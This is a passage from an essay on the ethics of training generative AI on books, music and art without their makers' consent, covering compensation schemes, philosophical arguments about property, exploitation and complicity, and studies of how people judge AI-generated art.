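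The developer in the first row would need a fund of about $435 billion to pay the novelist $3,100, roughly the settlement's average before legal fees. Settlements pay more because they cover a short list of books, while a fund divided evenly by token must also pay for every product description and forum post in the collection.

(Gero and colleagues give a much smaller figure, putting one book at 0.0000001 per cent of the data behind GPT-3. But their own sizes, 0.1 megabytes for the book and 700 gigabytes for the data, work out at about 0.000014 per cent.)

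Dividing payments by token count also assumes that all text is worth the same. Novelists could argue that edited books teach a model more than product descriptions do, and developers partly agree, since Olmo 3's makers repeated their best pages up to seven times. If a novel counted ten times as much as ordinary text, its share would still be about $70. So for most writers, a small payment from a general fund can't be the main form of respect, and a flat licence fee would have to be negotiated rather than calculated from token counts.

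### Payment per work or payment by use

A developer can pay creators a flat fee for each book, song or picture in the training data, however people later use the model. It can also pay them each time an output draws on their work, much like royalties. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of generative music, points out that flat fees don't grow with a company's revenue or account for some works contributing more than others to an output.

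If a music generator sets aside $2 million a year to pay musicians and produces 10 million songs a year, it can pay 20 cents per song. A singer whose voice users request for 50,000 songs would earn $10,000. A session guitarist whose playing taught the model about rhythm would earn nothing, because users don't request the guitarist by name. If each received a flat fee of $1,000 instead, the singer would lose $9,000 and the guitarist would gain $1,000.

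Paying musicians by use would mean estimating each one's influence on every song. *What's a Credit Worth?* simplifies this by scoring a musician's whole catalogue instead of each track, and combines a fixed fee with royalties that depend on the score. It also calculates how much is lost when the score is inaccurate.

Incentives may be a bigger problem than inaccuracy. In *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs*, Keating, Torp and Smith (2026) examined TRAK and LoGra, two leading methods of estimating a training text's influence on a model. They found that a company could keep the benefit of authors' works while shifting the measured influence, and so the payments, to copyright-free text of its choice.

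The toy model that completes "the sea was" roughly shows how such a shift is possible. Of its ten sentences, Ben and Cara each wrote three that say "calm", and Ben's influence on that word was 0.17. If the developer adds three copyright-free sentences that also say "calm", the probability of the word rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Without Ben's sentences it would now be 0.60, so his influence falls to 0.09, and the developer owes him about half as much while still having everything he wrote.

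Simpler payment arrangements avoid estimating influence. Getty Images trained a generator only on its own licensed library and pays contributors through its existing royalty system, according to *Dream machine* (2026), an essay arguing that tools trained with consent can succeed commercially. An agency still has to choose a rule for dividing the money. One of Gero and colleagues' interviewees, a novelist and journalist who had used language models creatively, suggested compensating creators for the disruption instead, through grants or a tax. That could support the guitarist and the beginner as well as the famous singer, but it would not let any of them refuse the use of their work.

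## Is it wrong to use a tool trained without consent?

Creators mostly complain about what companies did. Someone deciding whether to open a chatbot copied no books and ignored no refusals, so it takes a further argument to get from the company's conduct to the user's:

1. The tool's value depends on works that developers used without their makers' agreement.
2. Using the works in this way wronged the makers.
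3. Someone who knowingly benefits from a wrong shares in it, or at least has a reason to avoid it or help repair it.
4. So users have a moral reason to refrain, choose another tool or make amends.

The conclusion is only that users have a moral reason to avoid such tools, and other reasons can outweigh it. A nurse who must explain a drug dose to a patient, with no interpreter on the ward, may have some moral reason to avoid the chatbot and a much stronger one to use it.

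### How much the tool owes to the works

The novelist Robin Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, believes that human writing supplies about 90 per cent of a language model's value, with software and chips supplying the rest, though he would accept a figure of half. He thinks there would be little to discuss if the figure were 10 per cent or less.

These are guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure data's share. A model requires both data and computing, and the Shapley method of dividing credit gives two indispensable ingredients half each, the same as Sloan's lower figure. But if we split computing into software and chips, data gets only a third, although the model is the same. The argument holds either way, because it requires only that data's contribution be large.

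A single work contributes almost nothing to a generative model. A writer quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) points out that no single author is very valuable to AI developers, and calls withholding consent "primarily a psychological victory". That affects authors' bargaining power, but it doesn't excuse the developer. A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of 100 million accounts has still taken a million dollars, even if no customer notices the loss.

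A better objection is that developers could have managed without the unlicensed works. In 2025 a group led by EleutherAI, a non-profit, trained a language model called Comma only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, which was then two years old. So permitted text is enough for a useful model, though this is weak evidence that it would be enough for a leading one. The objection only partly helps the developer, because if the unlicensed works made little difference, the tool benefited less from them but the company also had less excuse for taking them.

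### Why the makers might have a complaint

A bakery depends on the invention of the oven, but it does not wrong the inventor's heirs by using one. People whose work was used as training data therefore need a ground for complaint beyond the fact that their work was useful. Writers on the subject offer at least four, and each depends on different facts.

*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) considers several meanings of "theft", the word artists use when protesting against image generators. Nobody has lost a painting, as in a heist, and generators reproduce training pictures too rarely for plagiarism to explain the whole complaint. Goetze argues that AI developers take artists' labour. The argument draws on John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who held that people own themselves, so they own their work, and so they own what they make from materials that are free for anyone to use. For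 an illustrator, those materials include techniques, ideas and old stories. A thief who bakes a cake from a farmer's stolen grain has also worked but has no right to the cake, and Goetze thinks the AI developer is in the same position.

The farmer, however, can no longer sell the grain, while the illustrator still has her drawing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick also asked why mixing my labour with a thing should make it mine. If I pour my tomato juice into the sea, I lose the juice and do not gain the sea. Goetze sets this puzzle aside. But even if Locke was right, owning something does not settle which uses the owner may forbid. A homeowner can keep strangers out of her house but can't stop a passer-by from sketching it.

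So the property argument needs a reason to count training as a forbidden use. The philosopher James McIntyre suggested one in 2026 by comparing websites to art galleries, whose owners may ban photography while letting visitors look. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this gives the right to refuse to the gallery's owner rather than the artist. Few artists can dictate terms to a gallery, let alone to Instagram, whose owner, Meta, has trained AI on public posts going back to 2007.

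Exploited labour is a separate ground for objection, although Goetze conflates it with property. People can be exploited for work they don't own. Karl Marx's factory workers owned neither the machines nor the cloth, but he objected that their employers paid them less than their work was worth. As Goetze notes, artists differ from those workers because they own their tools and never sold the AI developers anything. Copyhype, a blog that favours strong copyright, points out that nobody questions paying AI companies' engineers, chip suppliers or electricity providers, and asks why authors should be the only suppliers who work for nothing.

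We often benefit from other people's work without paying for it, and this isn't always exploitation. A café may get customers because of the well-kept gardens on its street, but we don't say that it exploits the gardeners. The case against AI developers is stronger because they deliberately collected the work, gave its makers no chance to refuse, and sell the result. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that imitation intensifies worries about exploitation by making the connection to the original workers more apparent. This would explain why illustrators feel more exploited than people who wrote product reviews, although the reviewers' work was used on the same terms.

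The technology ethicist Matthew Gaudet acknowledges that millions of writers never consented, but argues that giving the public access to AI is fair compensation. This suits a forum user who once answered questions about bicycle repair and now gets such answers from a chatbot, but a free image generator does not compensate an illustrator whose clients have switched to it. The proposal also gives people who contributed nothing the same as those who contributed a life's work.

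Using people's work without asking can be disrespectful even if it violates no property right and causes them no loss. On a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, it is wrong to treat people merely as a means to one's own ends, and using their work for a purpose they would reject, without asking, can do that. Goetze argues that this differs from artists studying one another's pictures without asking, because people share work under expectations. An illustrator who posts a drawing knows that other artists may learn from it and is generally glad if they do, but until recently she had no idea that companies were collecting it to build image generators. Goetze compares her situation to that of people who posted family news on Facebook for their friends, and whose details the company then used to target advertising.

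This argument depends on when the work was posted. A photographer who posted in 2012 could not have expected AI training, while one who posts today almost certainly does. But expecting training is not the same as agreeing to it. If it were, companies could gain permission by ignoring people for long enough. Explicit refusals are clearer, and according to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels forbid AI training on the copyright page. These notices probably lack legal force, but a developer who ignores one can't claim to have misunderstood the author's wishes.

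The objection most people think of first is that generators harm artists by competing with them. *Dream machine* describes this as a transfer of wealth from a scattered group of creative workers to a few technology platforms and their shareholders. Goetze makes the philosophical case with another of Locke's ideas, that people may take from what is common only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Generators don't use up pictures, but Goetze argues that their speed and scale leave too little room for anyone else to earn a living. Goetze also thinks they fail John Rawls's test that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, because generators enrich large companies while making struggling artists poorer.

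Rawls, however, was writing about the basic institutions of a whole society, and the worst off in a society are not the same people as the worst off in illustration. A cheap tool that harms illustrators might help people who could never afford a translator. The harm also doesn't depend on a lack of consent. Bookkeeping software eliminated clerks' jobs without copying anyone's ledgers, and artists could lose the same commissions to a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures as to Midjourney. Goetze accepts much of this and concedes that paying royalties to artists would not cure the injustice.

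The consent objection adds that the developer used the illustrator's own work to compete with her. Sloan calls this "pulling the ladder up behind you". The illustrator's resentment resembles that of an employee whose boss asks her to train her replacement, except that the employee can resign.

### Learning, sharing and public benefit

Developers often answer all these complaints by saying that a model learns from works as people do, so if training is theft, art school is too. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar comparison because of scale, and Sloan rejects this one for the same reason. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training, also because of the volume of material that AI systems can process. Scale changes what is permissible in other areas. Walkers may pick blackberries from a hedge, but a firm that stripped every hedge in the county with machines could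 not defend itself by saying that walkers do the same. Still, scale mainly supports the complaint about competition, and it doesn't show that each of the billion copies was wrong.

Bozenhard argues that human learning differs in kind from machine training. People who draw on others' work have what he calls inspirational responsibility, meaning that we can ask for their reasons and praise or blame them for how they do it, as when we praise James Joyce for what he did with the *Odyssey* or blame a plagiarist. A model can't be held responsible in this way. If people stopped caring about this responsibility, Bozenhard argues, they would also stop caring about originality and giving credit, so society has a reason to restrict machine training but not human learning.

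A photocopier can't be held responsible for anything either, and that alone doesn't make photocopying wrong. We hold the person using it responsible. Bozenhard considers whether developers could be responsible for what goes into the training data, and worries that the responsibility would be spread among too many people. But in some cases it is easy to locate, as when somebody at Anthropic decided to download Library Genesis. The comparison with learning is misleading for the same reason, because the model didn't choose its reading. A company copied the books to build a product, and we can judge that act without deciding whether the model "learns".

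Defenders of open knowledge worry that requiring consent for training would restrict people as well as AI companies. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, giovanh (2025) warns that a right to refuse training would be a right to control learning, so a publisher could sell a book but forbid buyers to learn from it when making something new. Techdirt (2023) argues in *Publishing a Book Means No Longer Having Control Over How Others Feel* that anyone who publishes gives up control over how others respond, and that readers now include machines. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, has defended fair use because it fears that rules aimed at AI companies will also restrict researchers. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, adds that restricting access to public information would favour the largest AI companies over start-ups.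 He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, but his point doesn't depend on that interest, since a company with billions to spend can buy licences that a university can't.

Rights over works can be narrow, however. Anyone who buys a play may read it, quote it and learn stagecraft from it, but needs permission to perform it in public. That rule hasn't stopped anyone from learning to write plays, and a right over commercial AI training could be as specific. The appeal to openness also fits some developers much better than others. Olmo 3's developers trained it on public pages and released the model, the data and the method, while a company that trains on the same pages and keeps all three secret adds nothing to the commons it learned from.

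Sloan gives most weight to public benefit. If the tools mainly produce writing and pictures that crowd out human work, he thinks their use of human writing is not acceptable. If they help to cure diseases, he would accept the damage to the arts. He judges image generators "probably not okay" because they only make more images, and general models such as Claude "probably okay". Translation and programming count in their favour. In February 2025 he put the chance of great scientific benefits at between 10 and 50 per cent, when there was much less evidence of AI making discoveries than there is now.

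Benefit can justify taking something without removing the duty to pay for it. A government may force a farmer to sell land for a railway because the public needs one, but it still has to pay for the land. If generative tools do as much good as their makers hope, the makers will also find it easier to afford compensation.

Sloan's test applies to how a tool is used, which the user decides. The nurse and a publisher who wants five hundred cheap thrillers might subscribe to the same chatbot. So the public-benefit defence can excuse the nurse's use without excusing the publisher's.

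### From the company to the user

Suppose the developer wronged the people whose work it used for training. Most users came to the tool after training ended, so they could not have contributed to that wrong. Philosophers have two ways of connecting someone to a wrong that has already happened, and the difference matters for what users should do.

Complicity means taking part in a wrong that someone else commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that its seriousness depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes, how freely and knowingly they do so, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A subscriber contributes a little money towards the next model, and often some conversations to train it on. She may know how developers get their data, but she doesn't share the aim of getting it for nothing. On this account she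 is only slightly complicit, and mostly in future training.

Goetze describes how users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and others reported falling interest in their commissioned work. A person who types a living artist's name to avoid paying the artist is more directly involved than a remote accomplice, because that person chooses whom to imitate.

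A person can benefit from a wrong without contributing to it. In a 1975 article on preferential hiring, Robert Fullinwider imagined a man who comes home from holiday to a newly paved driveway. His neighbour had paid for the paving, but the neighbour's enemy had switched the instructions. Fullinwider thought the man owed his neighbour nothing, because he had neither sought the benefit nor been able to refuse it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argued instead that innocent beneficiaries who sincerely condemn an injustice must be willing to help undo its effects.

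Chatbot users have a reason to act even without Butt's stronger view, because they seek out the benefit, and those who have read the news do so knowingly. But neither account makes them chiefly responsible for putting things right. The developer is still in business and can pay, so a user's first contribution may be to support rules or settlements that make it pay.

The most common objection is that one user makes no difference. In *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, agrees that the AI industry does harm and that causing even a small harm is wrong. But he argues that using a chatbot, or even paying for one, causes no harm, because investors rather than subscribers keep the companies going. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if everybody boycotted it. That goes too far, because investors only fund companies that they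 expect to have customers eventually. Bowman is more convincing when he says that people empower the industry by promoting its products uncritically. A head teacher who tells a thousand families that every child needs a chatbot probably helps the company more than a single subscriber does.

Shelly Kagan replies to this kind of objection in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with the example of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25, so each purchase accounts for one chicken on average. Similarly, if an AI company scraped another batch of unlicensed books for every million new subscribers, each new subscriber would have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a very large amount of copying.

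Mark Budolfson and other critics answer that real supply chains have so much slack that one purchase has far less than the average effect. AI is an especially clear example, because copying is cheap and companies want as much good text as they can get, regardless of how many customers they have. Refusing to use a tool therefore probably does little to reduce scraping. Switching to a competitor that trains on works it has permission to use may do more, because companies such as Adobe already advertise their sources and can see whether that wins customers.

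Other philosophers deny that making a difference is what counts. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the current to a thousand victims by too little for anyone to feel. Each could say he hurt nobody, though together they inflict agony. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. His view covers the torturers and would cover a developer's engineers, but it fits customers poorly, since buying from a company isn't ordinarily taking part in its plans.

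The objection doesn't count against the idea that beneficiaries owe something. The man with the paved driveway might owe his neighbour because he benefited from the paving, even though he made no difference to whether it was done.

Making amends is harder in practice. If a subscriber pays $240 a year and accepts Sloan's lower figure, $120 of that reflects other people's works. Dividing the $120 by tokens across a collection the size of Olmo 3's main mix would give an 80,000-word novel about two ten-thousandths of a cent, which is too little to send. She would do better to commission an illustrator, buy books new or give to a fund for writers, though the money may not reach the people whose work helped her.

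### Facts that would change the verdict

Learning more about training data can strengthen or weaken the argument at some points and leave it untouched at others.

| Step in the argument | Would change the verdict | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| The tool depends on the works | Evidence that a model trained without them does as well | Evidence that removing one book changes nothing |
| Property | The makers had given the works away for any use | The model can't reproduce the works |
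| Exploited labour | The makers get a share on terms they could have refused | The developer bought second-hand copies |
| Disrespect | The makers agreed, or the developer honoured an easy way to refuse | A court ruled the training lawful |
| Competition | People use the tool for work that the makers never sold | The developer had a licence for every work |
| The user's share | The user had no real choice, or the developer has since compensated the makers | Training ended before the user signed up |

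The table also shows why people who agree on the facts still argue. Learning that a developer pirated the books it trained on will shock someone who cares about property, but it is almost irrelevant to someone who cares only about illustrators' incomes. Hearing that a model memorises very little may reassure a novelist who fears copying, but not one who wanted to be asked.

Users seldom have these facts because most leading developers publish little about their data. That excuses some of their ignorance, but a company that does not disclose its sources has not earned the benefit of the doubt.

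### A model trained only on permitted works

One such model is the Cornell image generator, trained on Creative Commons pictures. Everything Is Remix's *When is it okay to use AI art?* names Adobe's Firefly as the exception among commercial image generators. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* called a generator trained on a consensual dataset "more ethical to me".

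With such a model, the complaints about property and disrespect largely disappear, as does most of the complaint about exploitation if the terms were fair, but the complaint about competition remains. Goetze is not quite consistent on this point. In a footnote, Goetze suggests that some smaller image generators would avoid the ethical faults of diffusion models if their developers used public-domain or permitted pictures. But in the main text, Goetze objects to speed and scale, which permission does not reduce.

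Permission can also be limited or incomplete. A photographer who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2009 was probably thinking of bloggers, and may have required credit, which generated pictures do not give. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images came from other AI generators, including Midjourney, so some unlicensed work may have reached Firefly indirectly. Users who choose such a tool have still done what the argument gives them reason to do, because they took the better option available.

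Some people will object even to models that raise no consent problem. The Prindle Institute (2025) asks how critics would feel about a model trained entirely on public-domain art, or about an artist who trains one only on her own pictures. Anyone who dislikes the second case as much as Midjourney has an objection other than lack of consent, perhaps that machines shouldn't make art. That may be a good objection, but facts about training data can't settle it.

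### A model trained on bought books

Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Buying a book avoids one definite wrong, taking it without paying what any reader pays, but it doesn't fix much else. Stephens, in *Is it Ethical to Use Pirated Content for Commercial Purposes?*, points out that where the law requires only lawful access, as in Singapore, a company can comply by buying a single copy. If that copy cost $20, the author might receive a dollar or two for a use that helps to serve millions of customers. Nobody has asked for her consent, and the model competes with her just as it would if the company had pirated the book.

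This case depends on whether AI training is like human learning. A person who buys a novel, studies it and becomes a rival novelist owes its author nothing more. If AI training is like that, buying the book is enough, and the model's training gives users no reason to avoid it. If training is a separate use, buying the book doesn't give the company the right to train on it, just as buying a script doesn't give a theatre the right to stage the play. Someone who finds both comparisons partly right should conclude that users have a weaker reason to avoid this model than one trained on pirated copies.

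### A pupil whose school requires the tool

A fourteen-year-old must use a particular chatbot for her history project or lose marks. Bowman says that using a generative model is certainly not unethical "if you have no choice", and by Lepora and Goodin's standards she is hardly complicit, because she acts under pressure and pays nothing. Her position resembles that of the man with the driveway, except that she knows about the benefit. She could ask to do the project another way, but if the answer is no, she does no wrong by using the chatbot.

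The school did have a choice, since it could compare products, ask the supplier about its training data and offer an alternative. Its contract may also cover a thousand pupils. It therefore bears nearly all of the user's share of responsibility. If the pupil goes home and generates birthday cards in a living illustrator's style, that is her own decision, though her age still reduces her responsibility.

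### A novelist who uses it while objecting

A novelist finds that a company trained a chatbot on three of her books without asking. She signs an open letter against it, and uses the same chatbot to check the German in her fourth. This doesn't make her a hypocrite, because she objects to how the company got the books and never said that nobody should use the tool. Similarly, a woman who fought the council for taking part of her garden to widen a road can drive on it without withdrawing her complaint. On Gaudet's view, using the chatbot is even a way for the novelist to collect what the company owes her.

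Her consent covers the use of her own three novels but not the use of other people's, which she also benefits from. Butt's demand for sincerity applies more strongly to her than to a casual user, because she has publicly condemned the practice. She can meet it by continuing to press for all the authors to be paid, or by switching to a tool with better-sourced training data if one can handle the German.

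How she uses the chatbot also matters. Correcting a German verb takes no readers from anyone. But if she asked it for chapters in the style of a rival whose books were also in the training data, she would be doing to the rival much of what she accuses the company of doing to her.

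## Whether knowing more changes moral judgement and behaviour

Suppose a friend tells the café owner that the image generator's developer copied millions of pictures without asking their creators. The owner might not believe it, or might believe it but decide that the copying harms nobody. Even an owner who thinks it was wrong might make next month's poster the same way, because the generator is free and takes a minute. Facts about training change behaviour only if people believe them, think the copying was wrong, and care enough to give up a convenient tool. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions one at a time.

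### What users think the tool is doing

Chatbots sometimes invent facts and references, which researchers call hallucination. People's explanations of it show how they think the tool works. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students why it happens. Fifty-two answered, and nine of those said they weren't sure.

Some students thought chatbots look up answers in a database. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". On this view, a chatbot makes something up when its search finds nothing. Other students correctly described chatbots as predicting text. Over 40 per cent of the comments that blamed the way chatbots produce text mentioned statistical prediction, and one student wrote that the answers don't come from a database.

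Shoufan and Esmaeil write in their summary that "many" students described something like a search engine, but in their detailed results they write of "some students" and give no count. The students also answered online, where they could have looked up the explanation or asked a chatbot for it. So the study shows that some people about to graduate in computer engineering still picture a chatbot as a database, but not how common this is.

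Misunderstanding how a tool works can distort people's moral views as well as their expectations, as it did for the skilled prompter who believed that a chatbot searches a database. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that people who blame hallucination on gaps in a database may expect it to disappear once the data is complete. Someone who believes this would see copying more books as a way to fix the problem.

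The students' answers also leave out the people who wrote the training text, because the question was about errors. A student can know that a chatbot predicts words but not that some developers trained on pirated novels. People's ratings of their own knowledge don't show whether they know this. Loakman and Lin cite a 2020 Australian survey in which most people understood AI well enough, even if they thought they didn't.

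### Four sentences about how AI art is made

In *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* (*Cognition*, 2025), Ionela Bara, Richard Ramsey and Emily Cross of ETH Zurich directly tested whether knowing more changes moral judgement. They ran three experiments with 100 people each and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Bara described the work for general readers in *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (*Scientific American*, 2026).

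For the first experiment, the researchers used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 20 landscapes and 20 portraits in the manner of Joaquín Sorolla, a Spanish Impressionist. Half the participants saw the pictures with no explanation. The other half also read four sentences, which explained that:

- an AI algorithm had made the image from a written description
- the algorithm had first learned from a large dataset of art images and their descriptions, "such as the artist's name"
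- it could then make new images from prompts that named an artist, a style or a subject

Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use AI to produce such art, to earn money or prestige from it, and to label it as conventional art. Those who had read the explanation found these practices less acceptable, especially when someone gained money or artistic acclaim. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the difference probably comes from the text rather than from the kind of person who reads about AI.

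It is harder to say what in the text caused the effect. The four sentences don't mention consent, copyright or payment. Readers may have worked out that nobody had asked the artists, or they may have noticed that the user only has to type a description and decided that such a person deserves neither the money nor the acclaim. The second explanation fits the results on money and acclaim rather well, and it doesn't involve training data.

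The example also differs from the cases that trouble artists most. Sorolla died in 1923, so an imitation can't take commissions from him. The text doesn't name him, and many participants may not have recognised the style. Its description of the training data is also a little misleading, because a reader could easily imagine a collection of only paintings, whereas general-purpose image generators train on captioned pictures of every kind.

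The small sample is another reason for caution. Each group had about 50 people, enough to reliably detect a fairly large difference but not a small one. Differences found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether success makes AI art more acceptable by telling participants that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This had no clear effect on the moral judgements of participants who had learned how the pictures were made, although people often treat prestige as a sign that something is good. The question also arose in practice soon after the experiments. In early 2025 an auction of AI art at Christie's in New York raised more than $700,000, while over 6,000 artists protested about how the models were trained.

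The third experiment tested for attitudes people might hold without reflecting on them. Participants saw Impressionist paintings, some by people and some by AI, next to a pair of labels such as "AI art" and "bad". They had to press a button quickly if everything matched and hold back if it didn't. Someone who links AI art with badness should respond faster and more accurately to that pairing than to "AI art" and "good". The researchers found no reliable link in either direction.

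Bara concludes from this that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. But none of the three experiments followed anyone over time, and the people in the third had received no explanation of AI, so that experiment doesn't show whether learning more would have changed their quick reactions. The results support the narrower conclusion that most people probably have no settled dislike of AI art and that a few plain sentences can make them more critical of it.

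### Does the art look worse?

Bara writes in Scientific American that the explanation did not change the pictures' aesthetic appeal, but according to the paper's abstract, it reduced both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal. The conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, gives the same result. The abstracts are the safer guide because they agree with each other and were written for other researchers. The claim that learning about AI changes people's moral judgements but not their aesthetic ones is therefore not settled.

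Other research suggests that any effect on beauty is small. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that knowing AI helped to make a picture had small negative effects on perception and emotional response, and a moderate effect on how meaningful people found the picture. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, background information about human-made art also increases people's understanding and interest more than their pleasure. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026), using a personalised AI earned artists more credit for their pictures but did not make people find the pictures more beautiful.

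After reading about AI, people might have called the pictures less acceptable because they liked them less, which would weaken such experiments as evidence of moral reflection. A large change in moral ratings alongside a small change in beauty ratings would count against this explanation.

### A lesson with three volunteers

Lessons give students more than four sentences of information, so they ought to be a better test of whether knowing more changes moral judgement. In *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI*, Lamberti, Kim and Lawrence (2026) asked students in two introductory computing classes at George Mason University in Virginia the same seven questions before and after showing them a video. The questions included whether it is okay to use generative AI to make art in the style of a living artist, and in the style of a dead one.

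Of the 68 students enrolled, three let the researchers use their answers. None changed their mind about imitating living artists. One became more accepting of imitating dead artists, and one decided that instructors may use generative AI for any task.

Three volunteers are too few to show that lessons don't change views on imitating living artists. Even if a lesson changed the mind of one student in three, there would be a 30 per cent chance (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) that none of the three changed theirs. Lamberti and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the answers. They suspect that so few students agreed because the researchers asked for permission only after the final exam, to avoid any appearance of pressure. Far more agreed in a similar study where they asked before the exam.

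### Why people who build AI object less

People who know more about AI can be less critical of how it is trained. In a 2025 survey, Loakman and Lin asked 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among practitioners, 31 per cent were in favour and 64 per cent against, compared with 4 per cent and 90 per cent of the public.

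Loakman and Lin present this as a result about copyrighted material, but the question did not mention copyright. Its examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, so some people may have been thinking of their own family photos rather than novels. "Explicit informed consent" also sounds like medical language, and few people like to say that it doesn't matter. Milder wording would probably have raised support in both groups, but it is less likely to have closed the gap between them, since everybody answered the same question.

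Self-interest, which Loakman and Lin raise themselves, is the obvious explanation, but it can't be the only one. Many AI jobs pay very well, and tracking down rightsholders would slow the work. But the public has interests too, because many people fear that AI will replace them. And nearly two-thirds of the practitioners opposed a practice that makes their work easier. Their opposition is more striking than the 31 per cent, for the same reason that the British government's 3 per cent was.

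People may also have chosen their jobs partly because of their views, in which case the practitioners' opinions came before their knowledge. Someone who thinks that training is theft is less likely to take a job in AI and more likely to leave one.

Who answered the survey also matters. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a website for finding survey participants. Eighty-three per cent of the public respondents thought AI was currently bad for society, and 56 per cent saw no overall benefit in any of the areas listed.

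A larger American survey by the Pew Research Center, which Loakman and Lin use for comparison, helps to show how much this matters. It asked about AI's long-term effects on society:

| Survey | Practitioners or experts with a favourable view | Public with a favourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin | 33% | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | 56% | 17% |

Both groups in Loakman and Lin's survey were much more negative than Pew's, but in each survey the practitioners were about three times as likely as the public to be favourable. So self-selection probably made both groups look less favourable without creating the difference between them. If the same is true of the consent question, real support could be noticeably higher than 31 and 4 per cent, with a wide gap still between the two groups.

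Knowledge might explain part of the gap. Practitioners know that models usually retain little of any one work, which may reassure them, and they know how hard it would be to ask everyone for permission. Loakman and Lin found that members of the public who worked in technology outside AI, about 30 per cent of that group, did not differ significantly from the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that technical knowledge in general makes people more permissive, although these workers may know no more about training data than other people do.

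A better comparison would be between members of the public who are more familiar with AI and those who are less familiar. Loakman and Lin asked about familiarity, but used the answers to exclude self-described practitioners who rated their knowledge low.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. The study measured willingness to use AI, not approval of how developers train it. Tully, Longoni and Appel attribute this greater openness to a sense of wonder, since a chatbot's poem seems magical to someone who doesn't know how the chatbot writes it. The link weakens for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Differences in how ethical people thought AI was did not explain the result.

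That finding makes it harder to credit AI literacy lessons with changing students' ethics. After a lesson on how image generators work, students might use them less only because the tools now seem less impressive, and the teacher might mistake this for a moral choice. The teacher would need to know the students' reasons to conclude that the lesson had prompted ethical reflection.

### From judgement to conduct

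Many people who disapprove of how developers get their data use the tools anyway. More than half of Loakman and Lin's public respondents used chatbots in their free time, and 90 per cent opposed training without consent. Even if the other 10 per cent all used chatbots, at least 40 per cent of the sample both opposed the practice and used chatbots.

Knowing what a generator learned from can also make people use it more effectively. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, examined about 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts and found an artist's name in 45.7 per cent of them. Greg Rutkowski, whose imitators were discussed earlier, was among the most popular. People who type a name like his must realise that the model has learned something from pictures associated with him, and this is a reason they type it. The figure counts prompts, not people, so a few enthusiasts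 may account for many of them. Some of the artists, such as Alphonse Mucha and Rembrandt, are also long dead.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether buyers care how artists are treated. They showed 168 people pairs of AI-generated prints priced from $14.99 to $49.99 and asked which, if either, they would be most likely to buy. The descriptions varied at random, and each included what the artist received. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to buyers without asking them to put a price on it.

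People valued a print more if the artist received a percentage of each sale than if the artist received nothing. They also valued an assurance that the AI had used no artist's style. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style had no clear effect, although with 168 people a modest preference for it could have gone undetected. An artist's style in itself added an average of $4.67 to a print's value for them. In a separate question, 87 per cent agreed that artists should be fairly compensated if an AI uses their style.

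Nobody in this experiment bought anything. The researchers also explained the payment options in detail beforehand, which drew more attention to the issue than a shop usually would. The results show that informed consumers like the idea of paying artists, but not whether they would actually do so.

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson (2025) recruited 654 Americans for *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They told participants about the novelist Jason Brown, then gave them the first part of a short story representative of his writing. GPT-4 had written the story, but only half the participants were told this. The rest assumed that Brown had written it. The story stopped at a tense moment, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. The researchers drew a price at random and charged it to everyone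 who had offered at least that much, so people had no reason to lie about their limit.

People who knew that an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary). They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less worthy of publication. But the amount they offered for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents, out of an average of about 18 cents.

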